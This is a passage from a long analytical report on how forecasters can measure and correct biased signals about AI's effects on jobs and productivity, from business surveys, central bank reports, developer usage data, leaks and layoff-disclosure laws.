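The bureau draws the survey's sample from its register of businesses, which also holds employment and payroll figures from federal tax records. Approved researchers can therefore link Calloway's answer about AI to its payroll in earlier and later years. They must swear to keep the data confidential, and the bureau reviews their results before publication.

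Researchers in Denmark and France have linked companies' answers to employment records. With linked records, a researcher can compare Calloway's headcount with that of similar claims processors that don't use AI, instead of asking the finance chief how many of her 20 unfilled jobs were due to AI. The comparison would still be misleading if Calloway had lost a client and the others hadn't.

Linking can also help with non-response. The bureau has records for businesses that didn't answer its survey as well as those that did, so researchers can check whether respondents were growing faster, though not whether the other businesses use AI.

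Even without payroll records, researchers who see individual survey answers can learn which kinds of AI use go with job losses, while the published totals show only how many companies have lost jobs because of AI. Bonney and colleagues found that companies were more likely to report a fall in employment if they had put AI into more business functions or made more operational investments in it. After accounting for those two factors, they found no significant link between job losses and workers' use of AI for their own tasks. A forecaster of employment should therefore pay more attention to how deeply companies have built AI into their operations than to how many of their workers use a chatbot. However, the same respondent described both the AI use and its effect on jobs, so a manager who thinks AI is transforming her company might exaggerate both.

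The bureau then has to prevent anyone from working out a company's answer from the published figures. If only Calloway and one competitor answered in a particular state and industry, and the competitor answered no, it would know from a published adoption rate of 50% that Calloway had answered yes. The bureau withholds such figures, so forecasters lose detail about industries with only a few companies in a state. It also withholds figures it considers unreliable, such as the employment-weighted adoption rate for agriculture and forestry in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. National estimates are affected much less, because about 117,000 businesses answered the survey during the winter when it included the extra AI questions.

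### What companies tell central banks

Central banks also promise companies anonymity, but they ask open questions and publish the answers as prose. In the US, the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks publish the Beige Book, a summary of business conditions, eight times a year. Each bank gathers reports from its directors and through interviews and online questionnaires with businesses, community organizations and others in its District. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Beige Book* (2026), these contacts "are not selected at random", and the banks try to assemble a diverse set of reliable sources. Each bank writes a chapter on its District, and each edition opens with a national summary.

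The process is fast. The September 2, 2026, edition used information the banks had collected by August 24, whereas the first official estimate of quarterly labor productivity takes about five weeks. But the summary leaves out how many companies the banks spoke to and how many of them mentioned AI.

The Fed's contacts have mentioned AI more often over the past year. In October 2025, some employers gave investment in AI as one reason for reducing headcount (Saphir, *US economic activity little changed, employment stable in recent weeks, Fed says*). The next month, a few firms said that AI had replaced entry-level positions (Fortune, 2025). In the April 2026 summary, most Districts had not yet seen a significant effect of AI on overall staffing (Minneapolis Fed, 2026). The September summary included reports of both positive and negative effects on the demand for labor.

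The October edition went further. *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that some companies in five Districts had shrunk by not replacing people who left, had delayed hiring or expected to add fewer jobs because AI had made them more productive. Most Districts still described little or no net change in employment. Ehsan also notes that only 197,000 people filed new unemployment claims in the week ending October 3. That fits the contacts' accounts, because leaving a job empty after someone quits doesn't normally add to claims.

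Mentions of job effects from AI in five of the 12 Districts could reflect effects at very few companies. Suppose each bank talks to 100 companies and mentions these effects if at least one company reports them. About five Districts would then mention them if 0.5% of companies were affected. If each bank instead waited for reports from five companies, the same result would suggest that about 4% were affected. A change in what the banks' economists consider worth mentioning could therefore look like a change in the economy.

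Public and confidential accounts of the same period can sound very different. *AI and the US Workforce* (CFI.co, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a bank's chief executive told analysts the bank had cut jobs by 30% or 40% in "discrete areas", and that the next day's Beige Book contained little sign of AI layoffs. Both accounts could be accurate. If those areas employed 5% of the bank's staff, a 35% cut there would reduce total headcount by less than 2%, and hiring elsewhere could offset the loss.

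The Bank of England has a similar network. Its Agents, who work in offices around the UK, talk to businesses and report to the committee that sets interest rates. The Bank's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2026), published on October 30, covers conversations from the six weeks to early October and has a section on AI. Contacts described companies moving from experiments to large-scale use. They said AI was affecting jobs mainly by leading companies to replace fewer leavers, recruit more slowly and take on fewer trainees. The Agents judged that there was limited evidence of AI reducing employment.

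US and French payroll records also show that the change has come through hiring. Payrolls don't depend on anyone's opinion, so the finding about hiring is fairly strong. The agreement between these sources is weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because the Agents also list weak demand, high labor costs and tighter employment rules as reasons for the lack of hiring, without estimating how much each contributes. Their contacts also read the news, and a finance director who has seen stories about AI replacing graduates may attribute her own smaller intake to AI.

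The Agents' conversations are more useful for understanding how AI affects companies than for counting how many it affects. Contacts in professional services said that clients were pressing them to share the savings from AI, and fees were rising more slowly. Customers may therefore be receiving part of the benefit, which would help explain why finance chiefs report productivity gains that don't show up in revenue. Most of the companies that were spending more on AI also said the money went on operating costs rather than capital investment, as one would expect if they rent their AI. Surveys with fixed answers could easily miss both points. But the contacts who discussed AI mostly use it rather than develop it, so the Agents' report is less informative about the companies that sell it.

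### What AI developers can see

Calloway's executives couldn't report that 60 employees use chatbots on their own phones, but the chatbots' developers have a record of the conversations. The developers usually can't tell that a person with a private account works at Calloway, so their data can reveal hidden use across the economy but not at a particular company.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes some of what it learns from usage data in the Anthropic Economic Index. For the January report, Anthropic (2026) took transcripts from its chatbot and its API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. It removed identifying details and then had Claude judge how complex each task was, what skills it required, how much autonomy the user had allowed, whether Claude had succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal. Anthropic published the combined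 results but not the conversations.

Claude is therefore grading its own work. If a claims handler asks for a letter, dislikes the draft and writes his own, the transcript still ends with a finished letter and no complaint, so Claude may count it as a success. Such mistakes would tend to raise the measured success rate, and a larger sample wouldn't remove them.

The March report by Anthropic (2026) covered February 5 to 12, when the company released Claude Opus 4.6. Some people probably used Claude differently that week because they were trying out the new model. Comparing that week with the November sample also mixes changes in how people use AI with changes in the model and in who its customers are.

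For its June report, Anthropic (2026) sampled at a higher rate to follow usage hour by hour and published separate monthly data for conversations and the API. It also introduced a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. The added detail helps, but a change in labeling can make comparisons with earlier reports harder, as new wording did in the Census Bureau's survey.

Usage data also cover only what happens in the conversation. Anthropic might see that Claude had drafted Calloway's letters in half the time, but not that the claims then waited for a doctor. The company acknowledges that it could not see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and in April 2026 it started a survey asking users how AI was changing their work. The survey can cover what the transcripts miss, but it has the problems of relying on what people report.

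One developer's customers are also a poor sample of all AI users. Suppose 1,000 accountants use AI every day, 500 with Claude and 500 with ChatGPT. If 200 of them switch from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic will see use among accountants fall by 40% and OpenAI will see it rise by 40%, although the total hasn't changed. In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a study of ChatGPT conversations, but it covered only consumer accounts, not those that companies buy for their staff. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work.

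Developers have a commercial interest in these releases. Evidence that people use AI successfully at work helps to sell it, and evidence that AI assists workers instead of replacing them may calm politicians. Anthropic says it wants to give researchers and policymakers time to prepare for AI's effects, which could also be a reason to publish alarming findings. The developer chooses which questions to ask, which weeks to study and which figures to release, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the original conversations.

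Outsiders can at least test whether the published figures predict anything in independent records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with payroll data that Anthropic had no part in collecting, and found that employment of young workers had fallen more in occupations where people handed whole tasks to Claude. They would have been unlikely to find such a clear pattern if the labels had been mostly noise.

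### Leaked documents and private remarks

Employees sometimes leak information their company would have kept private. In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents, which suggested that by 2027 Amazon could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US whom it would otherwise need. The Independent's *Amazon 'plans to replace more than half a million workers with robots'* (2025) attributes the estimate to the company's automation team.

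*Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, which reproduces the Times article, reports that the documents also "contemplate avoiding" the terms "automation" and "A.I." in discussions of robotics. The alternatives were "advanced technology" and "cobot", a word for a robot that works alongside people. If Amazon's executives had adopted this language, a researcher who counted keywords in their public statements could have recorded less automation while the company was installing more.

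Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company. It denied insisting that executives avoid certain terms. It also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but declined to say how many of those jobs would be permanent. The seasonal hiring doesn't refute the documents, because a company can hire temporary staff this winter and still expect to need fewer people in 2027.

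A more serious objection is that the documents came from one group. People who write internal documents have an audience too. An automation team that wants a bigger budget has reason to forecast large savings, just as a chief executive who wants a higher share price does. Leaks are also selective. Someone has to pass the document on and a newspaper has to find it interesting, so a memo predicting that robots would change little would not have made headlines.

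A forecaster can allow for this by asking how likely the document would be to exist if the company had not adopted the plan. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that Amazon's leaders have adopted the team's plan. If 90% of companies that had adopted such a plan would have a document like this, but so would 50% of companies that had not, the leak should raise her estimate only to about 44%. A signed budget for the robots would be much stronger evidence. If 80% of companies that had adopted the plan would have such a budget, but only 5% of those that had not, her estimate should rise from 30% to about 87%.

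Retellings of a leak add no evidence and often lose the qualifications. The 160,000 figure refers to jobs that Amazon might not need to fill, but headlines referred to replacing workers. Fox and Shorey (2025) wrote in *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* that Amazon "has deliberately sought to avoid" the terms, although the documents only contemplated doing so and Amazon disputed it. The Times, the Independent, and Fox and Shorey all relied on the same set of documents, so a forecaster who treated them as three sources would be overcounting the evidence.

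Executives' private remarks also reach the public through reporters. In January 2019, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that executives who worried about automation in public were privately racing to automate their own workforces. Executives may be franker with each other than with the press, but they also want to impress each other. Even if the remarks were sincere, they would have been a poor guide to total employment, which is higher in the US now than it was then. A company's plan to automate is weak evidence of how well the technology will work or how many people the company will hire for other jobs.

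### Google DeepMind's two accounts

An AI developer with excellent private data can still give differing public accounts of how much AI has helped it. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the result. In October, however, the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed the above-trend score of its new Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

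On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was speaking to the Financial Times, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). He also credited recursive self-improvement with the faster release schedule, under which Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but he didn't claim that the process runs without people.

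Some of these statements are easy to reconcile. If AI writes most of the lines in a code change and an engineer directs it, the change counts toward both the 75% and the 88%. AI could also be a major factor without speeding up progress. Suppose each year's improvement takes 40% more research work than the last because researchers have already made the easy ones. If the lab's staff grew by 10% and AI supplied the remaining increase of about 27%, progress would continue at the same rate, whereas without AI it would have slowed down.

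The two explanations of why the Gemini 4 models did so well are harder to reconcile. The lab may have learned something in the six weeks between them, or several causes may have mattered and each speaker picked a different one. The audiences also differed. Governments worry about AI that improves itself, which gives a lab reason to play it down in a report on the subject, while investors and potential recruits reading a newspaper interview may find it exciting.

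Outsiders can't settle the question because DeepMind keeps the index, its records of AI use and its computing budgets to itself. Its own staff may not know either, since they would need to know how fast the lab would have progressed without AI. For now the October account deserves more weight because it rests on an index the lab tracked over time, whereas "a major factor" could mean almost any amount. If the index rises faster over the next year than it has so far, while computing power and staff grow as before, Kavukcuoglu's account will be much more plausible.

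## How forecasters can correct and combine the signals

Even a company as well informed as Google DeepMind can give two different accounts of what AI has done for it, so a forecaster has to work out how each source is wrong and then combine them, rather than trust a single source.

| Source | What it measures | Coverage | Speed | Likely bias | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Share of companies using AI | US employers, mostly small | Every two weeks | Too low, because it misses hidden use | Worker surveys |
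| Executive panels | Past and expected effects on output and jobs | Hundreds or thousands of companies, many large | Occasional | Too high on productivity | The same companies' revenue and headcount |
| Worker surveys | Share of workers using AI | Individuals | Quarterly at best | Too low if workers hide their use | Developers' usage data |
| Earnings calls | Executives' claims and promises | Listed companies | Same day | Too high | Later revenue and investment |
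| Company filings | Reported use and risks | Listed companies | Quarterly or yearly | Too high if one counts every mention | Samples labeled by hand |
| Job postings | Demand for AI skills, and for work AI could do | Vacancies advertised online | Days | Too low on adoption, because they miss rented AI | Payroll records |
| Payroll records | Hiring and employment | One payroll company's clients | About two months | Too high if applied to the whole country | Household surveys |
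| Layoff announcements | Job cuts that employers blame on AI | Mostly large employers | Monthly | Either way | Later headcount |
| Central banks' contacts | How and why companies are changing | Companies the banks choose | Every six weeks or so | Unclear | Payroll records |
| Developers' usage data | Tasks that people give to AI | One developer's customers | Every few months | Too high on success rates | Independent payroll records |
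| Leaks | Internal plans | A few famous companies | Unpredictable | Toward dramatic plans | Later budgets and headcount |

Fast sources tend to have the largest biases, and some good sources collect data infrequently. According to Allen, the Atlanta Fed had asked its panel of executives its AI questions only once by April 2026, so the results showed a level but no trend.

### Weighing four readings

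A simple model splits every reading into three parts:

signal = true value + bias + noise

If the forecaster can estimate the bias, she subtracts it. She can't subtract noise, but she can give noisy sources less weight. The usual weight is the precision, which is one divided by the variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical size of the random error, so a source with half the typical error gets four times the weight:

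estimate = Σ [(signal − bias) / σ²] ÷ Σ [1 / σ²]

Here σ is each source's standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1/√(Σ 1/σ²).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster wants to know by what percentage AI has raised output per worker. Before looking at any company data, she guesses 1.0 percent, based on the record of earlier technologies, and thinks she could easily be off by a percentage point. Statisticians call this starting guess a prior and treat it as one more reading to combine with the data.

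| Source | Reading | Bias | Corrected reading | Standard deviation | Precision | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Executive survey | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 53% |
| Earnings calls | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Job postings | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 21% |

The precisions add up to 7.56, and the corrected readings multiplied by their precisions add up to 8.15. The estimate is therefore 8.15/7.56, or about 1.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.36.

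Without the bias correction, she would get 1.39%. The standard deviation would still be 0.36, so she would be just as confident in a less accurate estimate. The survey would add almost as much error as the calls, because its bias is a fifth as large but it has four times the weight.

The job postings reading requires an extra step because advertisements contain no productivity figures. The forecaster would have to convert a fall in advertisements into an amount of labor saved, and any error in that conversion would also affect the reading.

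She also doesn't know the biases exactly. If her figure of 1.5 for the bias in the calls could be off by about a point, the variance of the corrected reading doubles from 1 to 2 and its weight halves. The estimate moves to 1.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If she can't estimate a source's bias at all, that source should get no weight, however many transcripts it includes.

### Why a hundred calls may be worth two

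The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent, but executives' errors on earnings calls are correlated. Executives buy AI from the same few developers, answer the same analysts and read the same news, so in a quarter when excitement about AI is high, most of them will be too optimistic.

If the errors of any two calls have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* calls has a standard deviation of

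σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors were independent, averaging 100 calls would cut the standard deviation to 10% of a single call's. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, it would fall only to 71%, about the same as averaging two independent calls. Ten calls would bring it to 74%, and no number of calls could bring it below 70.7%.

A forecaster who has read 100 call transcripts should look for a different kind of evidence. If the precision of one call is set to 1, the 100 calls together have a precision of 1.98. Another call would add 0.0002, while an independent source as noisy as a single call would add 1.

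Sources can also share errors, since finance chiefs both fill in the surveys and speak on the calls. If the survey's error in the example had a correlation of 0.5 with the calls' error, the best weight for the calls would be zero, because they would add no useful information to the survey. The estimate would then be 1.01%.

### Estimating the bias

The most direct way to estimate a signal's bias is to compare its past readings with what happened. If a signal overstated a gain by 2.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5 points in five past years, the average error of 1.5 points is the estimated bias, and the standard deviation of the errors, 1.0 point, is the estimated noise. With only five years of data, the bias estimate could still be off by almost half a point.

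Companies' forecasts of their own AI use were at first too high and later too low. An accurate national forecast can also hide bias within industries. The national forecast for late 2025 was nearly right, but TechInformed reports that professional services and finance companies still underestimated how much their use would grow. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis says businesses may be getting better at these forecasts, but wants more years of data before confirming it.

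AI's effect on productivity has no such record, so a forecaster has to estimate the bias from something she can observe, such as revenue or investment, and hope that it also applies to productivity. The CFO Survey shows the risk. For 2025, the productivity gains that finance chiefs reported exceeded the gains implied by their own revenue and employment figures by about 1.1 points, at small and large companies alike. Subtracting 1.1 from every reported gain would be unreliable, because in the same executives' forecasts for 2026, the difference was 1.2 points at small companies and 0.5 at large ones.

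A better method is to measure a few companies properly. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), an article on using AI to turn text and other raw material into economic data, recommends applying a defensible measurement to a random sample and using the differences from the original data to correct the rest. Statistical agencies corrected inexpensive census answers this way long before AI, and Karasan's audit of company filings works on the same principle. Suppose 10,000 companies answer a quick survey and researchers visit 100 of them, chosen at random, to check log-in records and accounts. If the visits show gains 1.1 points lower on average than the survey answers, and the differences typically vary by 2 points, the researchers can estimate the bias to within about 0.2 points. They couldn't do this with 100 volunteers, because companies that welcome an inspection probably exaggerate less.

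A forecaster who can't measure a signal's bias can still look at changes in the signal, since a constant bias doesn't affect the trend. But changes are noisier than single readings. Suppose the executive survey's reading rises from 1.4% to 1.9%. The difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation √2 times that of one reading, or 0.7 points here, which is larger than the rise itself. And if the bias grew from 0.3 to 0.6 points between the readings, more than half of the rise would come from the growth in bias.

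Claims about the future need separate treatment, especially since they make up about 95% of what executives say about AI and productivity. A promise of 10% next year is a forecast, not a noisy measurement of this year's gain, so the forecaster can record it with its date and score it when the year is over. Otherwise she may count one gain twice if Calloway's chief executive promises the same 10% in 2026 and again in 2027. She can also use the results of old promises to discount new ones. Finance chiefs expected AI to add about 1.8% to revenue in 2026. If they later report 0.9%, a sensible forecaster would halve their forecasts from 2027 on until they become more accurate.

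Counting companies that don't disclose their AI use as non-users can make estimates too low. In the earlier example of companies that lose more by disclosing the more they use AI, it turned a true average of 50 into 17. Suppose that 300 of 500 listed companies describe their use of AI and 200 don't. The share using it could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. If researchers confidentially ask 50 randomly chosen silent companies whether they use AI, and 20 say yes, the best estimate is 380 out of 500, or 76%, give or take about 3 points. Without such a survey, a forecaster has to make an assumption about which companies stay silent, and should try more than one.

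### Asking in ways that protect or reward candor

Researchers can also reduce bias before it enters the data by changing how they ask. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of why people give answers that make them look good, distinguishes three motives: fear of concrete consequences, worry about what others will think, and reluctance to admit something to oneself. Privacy helps with the first two, but not when a manager who championed an AI system can't admit to themselves that it wasted money.

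List experiments ask people only how many statements on a list are true, so they depend on people counting carefully and honestly. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used one to study chatbot cheating among Vietnamese students. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against records for each individual, and in both a direct question was more accurate. In one of them, 85% of Ugandan firms that had evaded tax denied it when asked directly. The list didn't fix this, and false admissions rose from 5% to about 18% of all admissions, apparently because respondents misunderstood the task.

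In the randomized response technique, each of Calloway's 1,000 employees tosses a coin in private. On heads, he truthfully answers whether he uses AI without telling his manager. On tails, he says yes whatever the truth. A yes therefore doesn't reveal whether he hides his use. About 500 people get heads, and if 6% of them hide their use, 470 say no. The researcher sees only the 470 noes, but she knows that about half the employees got heads, so she can estimate the share who hide their use as 1 − 470/500 = 6%. The random error is about 3 points, half that of a list experiment on the same 1,000 people.

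The estimate will be wrong if people ignore the coin. If 60 employees get tails but refuse to say yes to something they haven't done, 530 people would answer no and the estimate would be −6%. Bursztyn and colleagues report that researchers do sometimes get negative estimates. On average the technique produces more admissions than direct questions do, by 11 points in one meta-analysis, but it often performs poorly when its results are checked against individual records. Elaborate protection can make a question seem more dangerous. In one set of experiments, fewer than 23% of participants trusted the technique to keep their answers anonymous, though most said they understood it.

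Simpler designs may do better than list experiments. In Egypt, Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025, *Unbiased and Accurate*) asked about irregular migration using the "ballot-bag", a more private kind of direct question. The results were close to those of a list experiment and much less noisy. Researchers can also ask people about others. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026, *Underreporting of AI use*) asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI and found a significant gap, which they attribute to students underreporting their own use. Some of the gap could come from students overestimating their peers' use, and students aren't employees, but a worker survey could easily add the same question.

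The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec invented in 2004, rewards honest answers even when nobody can check them. Weaver and Prelec (2013) describe it as a scoring method for multiple-choice questions. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores high if it is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of finance chiefs say that AI has raised their company's output per worker, and respondents predicted on average that 20% would. The score for yes is ln(30/20), about +0.41, and the score for no is ln(70/80), about −0.13.

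The method rewards honesty because people's own experience shapes their guesses about others. A finance chief who has seen a gain takes it as a sign that gains are fairly common, and she thinks colleagues who haven't seen one will underestimate how common they are. She therefore expects more people to answer "yes" than the group predicts, and a chief who has seen no gain expects the same of "no". Each gets the highest expected reward by answering truthfully.

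Some evidence suggests that it works. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed over 2,000 psychologists and found that such incentives led more of them to admit to dubious practices, especially those that were hardest to defend. But Lehmann (2024), reviewing methods of this kind, calls the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak", partly because most are too complex to explain to participants. Explaining the incentives can even backfire. *Belief Elicitation* tested a different payment rule, which economists consider the best available for getting people to state probabilities honestly. When participants received clear information about the incentives, only 15% consistently told the truth.

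A small payment means little to a chief financial officer, so a forecaster will probably learn more by asking executives for quantities that the company already records, such as how many employees logged in to the AI assistant last month. This keeps executives from deceiving themselves, though they can still lie to the forecaster.

### When forecasters follow each other

Many people estimate AI's effects by averaging published forecasts. But forecasters see each other's work, and economists have studied two ways this can make the average less accurate.

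Herding happens when people decide in turn. Suppose each of 100 forecasters has independent private evidence of either a large or a small AI effect, and that evidence is right two-thirds of the time. The first two both find evidence of a large effect and publish that forecast. The third finds evidence of a small effect, but it is outweighed two to one, so he also forecasts a large one. Everyone after him faces the same choice and does the same. The first two are both wrong one time in nine, and then all 100 forecasters agree on the wrong answer. If they had all published their own evidence, the majority would almost never be wrong.

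Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that something similar can happen when everyone decides at once. In their model each person wants to be close to the truth and also close to what others choose, as a bank economist might who would rather be wrong in company. Everyone sees the same public signal *y*, and each also has a private signal *x*. The best choice is

*a* = [α*y* + β(1 − *r*)*x*] / [α + β(1 − *r*)]

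where α and β are the precisions of the public and private signals, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching the others. Suppose the talk on earnings calls suggests that AI has raised productivity by 3%, a forecaster's own research suggests 1%, and both are equally precise. If she cares only about the truth (*r* = 0), she publishes 2%. At *r* = 0.5 she publishes 2.33%, and at *r* = 0.8 she publishes 2.67%.

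She is being rational. Her best guess is 2%, so she expects other forecasters' private research to average 2% too. They have all heard the public signal of 3%, so she expects their average guess to be 2.5%. By the same reasoning, she expects them to think that the average guess is 2.75%. Each further step of estimating what others think others think brings her closer to 3%.

The public signal's error then remains however many forecasts are averaged. If the truth is 1%, the private errors of 100 forecasters roughly cancel, but at *r* = 0.5 their consensus is still about 2.33%. Morris and Shin work out how forecasters should weight the signals if only the accuracy of the average matters. With 100 forecasters and equally precise signals, each should put 100/101 of the weight on her own research and only 1/101 on the calls, because the calls should count only once in the average.

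A reader who knew how much weight forecasters gave the public signal could work out what their private research implied. If they put two-thirds of the weight on a public signal of 3%, a consensus of 2.33% implies that their private research averaged 1%. In practice nobody knows the weights, so it's better to collect forecasts before the participants see each other's and to ask what each person knows that the others don't. Forecasters can also put too much weight on their private signals. Morris and Shin show that people who gain by being different do this, which might describe a pundit who wants to be the only one to have predicted an outcome.

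Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, confirmed for a wider class of models that wanting to match others makes people more sensitive to public information. Economists disagree more about whether better public information can do harm. Morris and Shin found that it can, but only when private information is at least eight times as precise as public information. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that their model actually favors transparency. Hellwig found that public announcements always make people better off in a model of companies setting prices. Almost no outsider has private information about companies' AI use that is eight times as precise as all the public information. The lesson for forecasters is a modest one, to avoid counting the same earnings calls more than once.

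### A forecast from 2026

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions, about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The median economist expected annual GDP growth of 2.5% for the rest of the decade, higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that the researchers compared it with. The May 2026 version of the paper has the same headline figure. Economists expected total factor productivity (TFP) to grow 1.2% a year, compared with about 1.0% recently and an average of 0.8% in the Congressional Budget Office's projections.

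Participants received background information, historical data and descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Company data entered their forecasts only through what they had already read. When asked why AI wouldn't speed up growth more, economists most often pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to show up in productivity. In the terms of the model above, their forecasts relied mostly on the prior.

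All four groups put GDP growth at 2.4% or 2.5%, probably because they saw the same chart of past growth. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because an error in reading the chart would affect all four forecasts.

Karger and colleagues corrected one bias that they could measure. Of the 4,866 experts they invited, 147 finished, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted these economists by experience and continent, which changed the results little. (The *AI Survey Appendix* describes a similar adjustment to the CFO Survey, which is weighted by industry and company size.) No weighting can correct for the possibility that economists willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI expect more from AI than those who aren't. The experts also had no financial stake in being right. They earned $100 an hour, with prizes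 for the best written reasoning, because paying for accuracy would have meant waiting until 2050.

The survey's best feature is that it separates how fast AI improves from how it affects the economy. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and expected TFP growth of 2.0% if it happened. If one treats the medians as averages, expected growth in the other 86% of cases must average about 1.07%, barely above the recent rate. A reader who thinks in late 2026 that the rapid scenario has become 50% likely can update the forecast to about 1.5%, the average of 2.0% and 1.07%.

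The same method gives a rough figure for jobs. Economists expected 61.0% of adults to be in the labor force in 2030, or 61.5% if AI progress was slow. The half-point difference is about 1.35 million people. Executives in the four-country survey expected about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028 across those countries, including the US. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, but they measure different things, since people who lose a job and look for another stay in the labor force.

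Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they expect different economic effects from very capable AI, rather than different rates of progress. Evidence from companies bears on that disagreement. A forecaster could take the survey's 1.2% as a prior and update it with corrected company readings, but she would need to allow for the company evidence that participants had already seen. She would also need to allow for a difference in scope, since the participants' TFP forecast includes any effects of trade wars and an aging workforce on growth, while finance chiefs are asked only about AI.

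### When correction fails

All of these corrections assume that the bias is constant or changes slowly. Allen thinks the bias in companies' reports of their AI use has probably changed direction. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, data security worries may have made people reluctant to admit using AI, whereas senior managers may now feel pressure to report it. If so, a correction from 2023 would push today's figure in the wrong direction.

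Changes in the law could have the same effect. Suppose a new rule makes lawyers cut boasts from scripts, and the calls' bias in the worked example falls from 1.5 points to 0.5. The reading from the calls drops from 3.0% to 2.0%, although AI's effect hasn't changed. A forecaster who still subtracts 1.5 gets 0.5% from the calls, and her combined estimate falls from 1.08% to 0.95%. The error is small because the calls carry only 13% of the weight. The same change in the executive survey's bias would move her estimate by more than half a point, because the survey carries more than half of the weight.

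She could estimate biases from recent data only, but she would then have less data. With noise of 1 point, she can estimate the bias to within 0.5 points from four quarters and to within 0.25 from sixteen. But sixteen quarters of data ending in late 2026 would go back to ChatGPT's release, and few people would assume that executives have talked about AI in the same way since then.

Comparing sources can reveal a change in bias. The difference between the corrected survey and the corrected calls has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1.0²), or about 1.1 points, so a gap of more than about 2.2 points would be suspicious. If the calls reading jumped to 5.0%, the corrected figure would be 3.5%, which is 2.4 points above the survey. She should then suspect that the bias in the calls has changed before she concludes that there is a boom.

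This check fails when fashion moves several sources together. If a wave of enthusiasm adds a point to both the survey and the calls, the gap between them doesn't change, and her estimate rises from 1.08% to 1.74%. Job postings might be unaffected, which would leave the survey 1.3 points above them. But noise alone could easily produce a gap that size, so she would probably put it down to chance.

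## How reporting rules could improve the evidence

Corrections can't recover information that companies never disclose, so lawmakers have begun to change what companies must disclose. By early December 2026, California and Connecticut had passed laws about AI and layoffs, New York's legislature had passed a broader bill, and several bills were before Congress. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, covers six federal bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, as some of the bills would require.

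### AI questions in layoff notices

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027, according to Giella. The state already requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, a rule that covers sites with at least 75 workers and layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must also state how many jobs it is cutting for that reason, in which occupations and places, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of technology it is. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

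Those details could be much more useful to a forecaster than New York's checkbox. If an employer reports that AI will take over the work of 60 billing clerks, anyone can check a year later whether it is advertising for billing clerks.

Earlier versions of SB 951 also required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators dropped that requirement, although payroll records suggest that most of the change has been in hiring. In its place, the state's Employment Development Department must report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. The department may recommend a hiring notice in that report, but it can cover other topics instead.

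Connecticut's governor signed *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) on May 27 (Boudjalis, *Connecticut's New AI Law*, 2026). Since October 1, the act has required employers that file a federal WARN notice with the state to disclose whether the layoffs "are related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change". The federal law covers employers with 100 or more workers, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A company that replaces an old warehouse system would have to answer yes, as would one that replaces clerks with a chatbot, so researchers will learn little about AI from the answers unless the state's form separates AI from other technology.

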